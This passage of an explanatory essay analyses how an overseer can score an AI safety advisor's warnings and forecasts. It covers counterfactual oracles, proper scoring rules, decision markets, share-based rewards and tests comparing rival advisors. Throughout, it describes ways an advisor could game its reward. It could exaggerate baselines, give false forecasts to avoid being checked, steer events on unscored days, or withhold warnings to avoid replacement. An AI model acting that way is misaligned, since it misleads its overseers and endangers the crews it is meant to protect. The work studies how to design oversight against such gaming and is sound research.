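If the overseer withholds some warnings at random, it can remove the outcomes from the files for those days and mix these files with the others. It can then compare the reviewers' average estimate for those days with how often accidents happened.

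At a withholding rate of 0.1, this gives only about 10 truly dangerous days a year. After five years, the accident rate on those days is still uncertain by about ±0.14, so the overseer can catch reviewers who say 0.60 when the correct figure is 0.40, but not reviewers who say 0.50. A reviewer could also pass by giving 0.205 to every dangerous-looking day, which is right on average but doesn't separate the truly dangerous days from those that only look dangerous. The overseer should therefore also check whether estimates are higher on the days that ended in accidents.

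When withheld warnings are available, though, the overseer may not need the reviewers to set b. It can instead use their estimate as the reference value in the randomised credit, where mistakes only add noise. The reviewers' judgement matters most for catastrophes and one-off events, where there are no withheld warnings to test it on.

Expert review also has to be far more precise when the possible harm is as severe as an explosion. If an explosion is as bad as 1,000 ordinary accidents and the response still costs 0.05, a pointless warning earns a reward as soon as reviewers overstate the chance of an explosion by more than 1 in 20,000. If they say 1 in 1,000 for a site where an explosion is impossible, the warning earns 0.95, nearly four times what the advisor gets for a useful warning about a scaffold. If the response is an evacuation that costs as much as a whole accident, the margin for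 error rises to 1 in 1,000, but probably no one can judge such small chances that precisely.

An overseer could instead allow the advisor only a few catastrophe warnings a year. The advisor would then gain less from a general tendency to overstate danger, and reviewers' ability to tell which sites are the most dangerous would matter more. The hospital studies suggest that experts can rank cases to some extent if the overseer consults enough of them.

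## Scoring forecasts of what happens when no warning is heard

The overseer can get estimates from past records, simulators and reviewers, but the advisor often has more information about a site than these sources provide. The overseer could therefore ask the advisor how likely an accident is if nobody hears its message. An advisor rewarded for averted harm would exaggerate the risk, so the overseer can instead reward it for an accurate answer, and check the answer only on days when the message was suppressed.

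### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, described this design for an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. An ordinary oracle tries to find a prediction that stays true once people have read it. Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle* predicts what would happen if nobody read the prediction. On the site-days it would work like this:

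1. Each morning the advisor submits a forecast q, the chance of an accident that day if nobody sees q.
2. A random draw erases the forecast on some days. Nobody sees it, and no warning goes out.
3. At the end of an erased day, the overseer records Y as 1 if there was an accident and 0 if there wasn't, and the advisor loses (q − Y)².
4. On all other days people read the forecast and act on it, and the advisor gets no score.

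If the true chance of an accident without a warning is p, the expected loss on an erased day is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The advisor can't change p(1 − p), and the other term is zero only when q = p. On a dangerous day, an honest forecast of 0.40 has an expected loss of 0.24. Exaggerating the danger to 0.60 or understating it to 0.20 raises the expected loss to 0.28. A payment like this one, which is highest on average when the forecaster reports its true belief, is called a *proper scoring rule*.

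An advisor scored on days when crews heard its forecast would have a reason to understate the danger, because crews who hear a higher number take more precautions, which makes the number wrong. On an erased day crews hear nothing, so 0.40 is the best answer. The score also gives the advisor a reason to reveal what it knows and the overseer doesn't. If the advisor gave the overseer's 0.205 for every dangerous-looking day, it would lose an extra 0.038 on each erased one.

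All of this requires that an erased forecast has no effect on the day. Armstrong writes the condition as

P(Y | history, erased, q) = P(Y | history, erased, q′)

for any two forecasts q and q′. A site manager who glimpses the number before the draw would break it.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, pointed out that this is a familiar kind of machine learning, in which a system keeps learning from randomly chosen cases while people use it. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that the random choice comes after the system has acted, so any case might become a training case. An advisor therefore can't limit its honest forecasts to the cases used for training.

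Armstrong also suggests comparing the oracle's forecast for an erased day with its forecast for an ordinary one, to see how manipulative a prediction might be. On a dangerous day, the two forecasts would be 0.40 and 0.10. But the gap of 0.30 is also the averted harm, so it can't show whether crews avoided accidents because they repaired a scaffold or because a false story kept them at home.

### Using the forecast as a baseline

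An honest forecast of the unwarned outcome is what the overseer needs for b. But if the overseer puts q into the same advisor's warning formula, the advisor again has a reason to exaggerate. If the withholding rate is 0.1 and the advisor raises q by d, it gains d on the nine days in ten when the warning goes out and loses d² on the day when it is withheld. By raising q from 0.40 to 1, the advisor gains an average of 0.54 per day and loses an average of 0.036.

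The overseer could multiply the squared error by a weight K. The advisor's best exaggeration is then 4.5/K, so reducing it to 0.01 takes a weight of 450. No weight removes it completely, because the penalty for a very small exaggeration is much smaller than the gain.

Using two systems would be safer. One only makes forecasts and loses reward for errors on erased days. The other issues warnings, and the overseer calculates its reward using the first system's forecast as the baseline. The forecaster gains nothing from a high baseline as long as it has no share in the other system's reward. The overseer has to suppress both systems' messages on days when it scores the forecast.

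### What the score leaves out

Erasing warnings on some days can lead to accidents that the warnings would have prevented. An overseer who refuses to erase warnings about explosions can never score forecasts of whether an explosion would happen without a warning. The forecaster might still be honest about explosions because it learned to be honest about smaller hazards, but the scoring doesn't reward it for doing so.

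The score's incentive is also weak. At a withholding rate of 0.1, reporting 0.60 instead of 0.40 raises the advisor's average loss by only 0.004 a day. Suppose the higher number would persuade the managers to close a site for the next five days, all of which would otherwise be dangerous. A closed site has no accidents, so the advisor could predict those days perfectly. Allowing for the chance that the draw erases the forecast, closing the site would reduce the advisor's later losses by about 0.11, far more than the 0.004 added by the higher report.

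The usual reply is to train the advisor on each day's score separately, so that influencing later days doesn't increase its reward. This doesn't guarantee that the trained advisor will optimize only for today's score. An advisor that optimized for next week's score could behave well on every erased day and still use the other days to steer events.

Several advisors can also spoil one another's erased days. Suppose two companies run counterfactual oracles on the same sites with separate random draws. When one forecast is erased, crews still hear the other nine times in ten. If crews who hear a forecast f take enough precautions to lower the chance of an accident from 0.40 to 0.40 − 0.75f, then a forecast that both systems can give and be right about has to satisfy

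f = 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × (0.40 − 0.75f),

which makes f about 0.24. That is almost the same as 0.23, the only forecast that would come true if crews heard it every day, so the erasures have achieved very little. If both companies used the same draw, all the forecasts would disappear together and the right answer would be 0.40 again. One overseer can arrange this for its own systems, but competing companies would have to cooperate.

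Rewarding accuracy gives the advisor no reason to look for the dangers that matter. Its expected loss is 0.24 on a dangerous day and about 0.01 on a quiet one, so an advisor that could choose which days to forecast would choose the quiet ones. The overseer therefore has to demand a forecast for every site-day. A high forecast isn't enough reason to warn, since some dangers are the same whatever the crew does. The overseer also needs to know the chance of an accident if the crew is warned.

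### Forecasts with and without the warning

Suppose the advisor gives two forecasts, q₀ for the unwarned outcome and q₁ for the warned outcome, and the overseer warns whenever q₀ − q₁ is more than 0.05. Only one of the two forecasts can be checked. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which people bet on the results of each possible action, and suggested cancelling the bets on actions that nobody took. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this rule gives forecasters a reason to lie.

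On a badly damaged scaffold, the chance of an accident might be 0.90 without a warning and 0.50 with one. If the advisor is honest, the overseer warns and the advisor's expected squared error is 0.25. If the advisor claims that the chance is 0.90 either way, the overseer stays silent and the expected error falls to 0.09. Nobody tests the false forecast of what would happen with a warning, and the chance of an accident is 0.40 higher than it would have been with one.

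*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which several experts forecast in turn, each paid for improving on the previous forecast. A company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind 2/5. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. An honest report makes the company choose wind, and the expert earns nothing because the report hasn't improved the forecast for wind. If the expert instead says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

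An overseer can remove this incentive only by giving every action some chance of being taken. Suppose the overseer would never stay silent after a certain report, and two advisors agree about everything except what happens after silence. That report earns them the same expected reward, because the overseer never sees the outcome they disagree about. In a market where later forecasts may change the decision, the overseer's choice must not affect the expected score. Under that condition, the same report is best for both advisors, so it can't be honest for both. With a single forecaster, there are technical exceptions to this rule, but Chen and colleagues think they are unlikely to be useful.

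Giving every action a chance isn't enough, because the advisor can still gain by changing the odds. The remedy in both papers by this group is to divide the score by the probability of the action taken, much as the overseer did with accidents on withheld days. For the damaged scaffold, the advisor's expected loss is then the same whatever it persuades the overseer to do:

| | Overseer warns with probability 0.9 | Overseer warns with probability 0.1 |
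|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error, unweighted | 0.234 | 0.106 |
| Expected squared error, each divided by the action's probability | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question has some chance of being marked, and questions less likely to be marked count for proportionately more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

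Besides withholding some warnings, the overseer must also send some pointless ones. If it warned on a random tenth of the 900 quiet days, the responses to those 90 warnings would be as bad as 4.5 accidents. It could lower that chance to one in a thousand, but it would then have to multiply the squared error on those warnings by 1,000. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011) that the largest possible payment grows without limit as the chance of any action approaches zero. An AI advisor's reward isn't money, but such rare, enormous scores would make its training very noisy.

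An overseer with several forecasters can run a decision market with these weighted scores. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) develops a version in which people trade securities instead of submitting probabilities. Traders expect the same payoff as under the scoring rule, though the spread of actual payoffs can differ. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022), simulated agents learned from such scores how to combine their separate information into decisions. These markets reward honesty in each forecast taken alone, but a trader who forecasts twice might still mislead the others and then profit by correcting them.

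### Paying the advisor in shares

An overseer who mainly wants good warnings can avoid choosing at random by giving the advisor a stake in the results. In the energy example, the company could promise one expert a percentage of the profit and ask which investment to make. The expert then wants what the company wants, so the company can always follow the recommendation.

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that if the overseer always follows the advice, essentially the only way to get both an honest recommendation and an honest forecast of its result is to give or sell the advisor shares in the overseer's project. If the overseer sells shares at a range of prices, the number the advisor buys reveals what it expects a share to be worth.

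Suppose a share in a site-day pays 1, minus the harm from any accident and the cost of any response. On a dangerous day, a share is worth 0.85 on average with a warning and 0.60 without. The overseer offers 100 shares, the first for 0.01, the next for 0.02, and so on up to 1. An advisor that recommends a warning buys 85 shares and expects a profit of 35.7. If it recommends silence, it should buy only 60 and expect a profit of 17.7. It does best by recommending the warning, and the overseer can infer from its purchase an expected total harm of 0.15.

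The overseer learns nothing else this way, and Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the overseer can't also reward the advisor for accuracy about other details, such as the chance of a particular kind of accident, without distorting the recommendation. In their example, the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, while a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. If there are four such equally likely outcomes, the advisor earns 0.25 under a standard accuracy score for recommending the good action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

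Giving an advisor shares is much like penalizing it for all the harm that happens, so the method works only if the overseer sees that harm every day, whether or not there was a warning. The advisor has no baseline to inflate, but the overseer never finds out that the chance of an accident without the warning was 0.40, so it gets good warnings without learning how much harm they averted. With several advisors, the overseer must also stop them from betting against the sites, since an advisor that profits from accidents has a reason to give bad advice.

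Giving the advisor a share of the organisation's gains and losses may not be enough if it cares about its reputation. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) models advisors who have such a share but also want to look competent. They propose too little because failed proposals go on the record and projects nobody proposed don't. In the model, the cheapest remedy is to pay them after failures instead of successes.

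Suppose an adviser needs an extra 0.06 on average to propose a project with a 60% chance of success. A bonus of 0.10 for success would provide it, and so would a payment of 0.15 for failure. If the average proposal has an 80% chance of success, the bonus costs an average of 0.08 per proposal, while the failure payment costs 0.03.

An AI advisor that expected to be replaced after too many apparent false alarms might withhold warnings in the same way. But the remedy is hard to apply here, because rewarding the advisor whenever no harm follows a warning would also reward pointless warnings.

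### Scoring two forecasters against each other

An overseer who replaces advisors needs to know which of two is better. It can give both the same question and pay each the amount by which its squared error is lower than its rival's. This is *zero-sum* scoring, because one system's gain is the other's loss. If the forecasts are q_A and q_B, then system A expects to earn

(q_B − p)² − (q_A − p)².

The unavoidable error p(1 − p) cancels out, so a system no longer gains just because a day is easy to predict. A can't affect q_B or p on erased days, so it still does best by forecasting honestly. If one system forecasts 0.40 on dangerous days and the other forecasts 0.60, the overseer would need about 92 erased dangerous days to be reasonably sure which is better.

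*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes this kind of competition for forecasts that influence decisions. Suppose two systems both know that the damaged scaffold has a 0.90 chance of an accident without a warning and a 0.50 chance with one. If both are honest, each expects to earn zero whether or not the overseer warns. Neither would gain by lying to prevent the warning, so the overseer could always choose the better action without randomising.

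This depends on the two systems having the same information. Suppose only system A can detect that a dangerous-looking day is truly dangerous. System B forecasts the averages for dangerous-looking days, 0.205 without a warning and 0.055 with one, while the correct figures for this day are 0.40 and 0.10. A's expected reward is 0.002 if the overseer warns and 0.038 if it doesn't, because B's forecast is much further off when there is no warning. If the overseer acts on A's forecasts, A can get the larger reward by falsely forecasting that a warning wouldn't help. The expert on solar power lied for the same reason.

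Two copies of one model with the same data would have nearly the same knowledge. They would also make the same mistakes, and the scoring would not penalize either copy for a mistake they both make.

### Judging advisors by their decisions

Sometimes an overseer has only a record of what each advisor recommended, with no probabilities. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) asks whether an outsider can tell from such a record which of two agents is better informed. His main example is a government, whose decisions have visible results, and an opposition, whose proposals nobody tries. With two AI advisors, an *incumbent* would decide whether crews get a warning, and a *challenger* would only record what it would have decided.

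Babichenko assumes that one of the two forecasters knows everything the other knows plus something useful, and that both care only about being judged the better one. An outsider gives each day a score, averages the scores, and picks the incumbent if the average is high enough.

Such a test exists if the incumbent and challenger choose at the same time. With two possible actions, the score is the value of the day's result when they agree and its negative when they disagree. The incumbent wins if the average score is zero or more, so it tries to match the challenger, while the challenger tries to differ. An incumbent that knows what each action is worth can randomize between them so that the average is zero whatever the challenger does. One that knows less will get the probabilities wrong on some days, and a better-informed challenger can use those days to push the average below zero.

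The test finds the better-informed system but makes the incumbent decide badly. Suppose both know that a day is worth 9 with a warning and 1 without:

| Score for the day | Challenger says warn | Challenger says stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent warns | 9 | −9 |
| Incumbent stays silent | −1 | 1 |

An incumbent that always warned would lose 9 every time, because the challenger would always say the opposite. To break even, it has to warn on only one day in ten. The average day is then worth 1.8, compared with 9 if it always warned and 5 if it decided by coin toss.

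Babichenko proves a more general limit for settings with two actions and simultaneous choices. No test based on average scores can always identify the better-informed agent and also guarantee more than half of the welfare that good decisions would bring, and tossing a coin already guarantees half.

Half of the best possible welfare is the worst case, but a higher share can still be a poor result. Suppose a safe day is worth 2 and a day with an accident is worth 1, ignoring the cost of responses. An incumbent facing an equally informed challenger would then warn on about 46% of the dangerous days, and 100 such days would have about 26 accidents. That is 91% of the best possible welfare, but always warning would have led to 10 accidents, and deciding by coin toss whether to warn would have led to 25.

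The bad decisions also make the comparison possible. Babichenko notes that if both agents chose what they thought best, the record couldn't show whether following the challenger would have gone better. His test pushes the incumbent to try both actions, so accidents on days when it stays silent provide the same kind of evidence as accidents on days when warnings are withheld. Tests that don't rely on average scores can achieve much higher welfare if the outsider accepts some chance of picking the wrong agent. These results are all theorems about perfectly strategic agents, and nobody has yet shown that trained advisors would behave this way.

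The order of moves also matters, because no test based on average scores works in general if one agent sees the other's choice before making its own. Babichenko finds an exception when one action has a known result and the challenger speaks first. Suppose stopping work for the whole day rules out an accident but causes a loss of 0.05. A day when the incumbent stops work scores zero. If the incumbent lets the crew carry on, the score is the harm minus 0.05 when the challenger had said to carry on, and 0.05 minus the harm when it had said to stop. The incumbent wins if the average score is positive, and otherwise the challenger wins.

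This test also identifies the better-informed system, but it rewards the incumbent for making the wrong choice when the challenger says to carry on. If the incumbent knows that the day is dangerous, it gains 0.35 on average by letting the crew work, because an accident would show that the challenger was wrong. If the day is quiet, the incumbent stops work so that nobody sees the challenger's good advice succeed.

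Even this test fails if the incumbent has to choose first. Once the incumbent has stopped work for the day, a challenger that knew the scaffold was sound cannot prove it.
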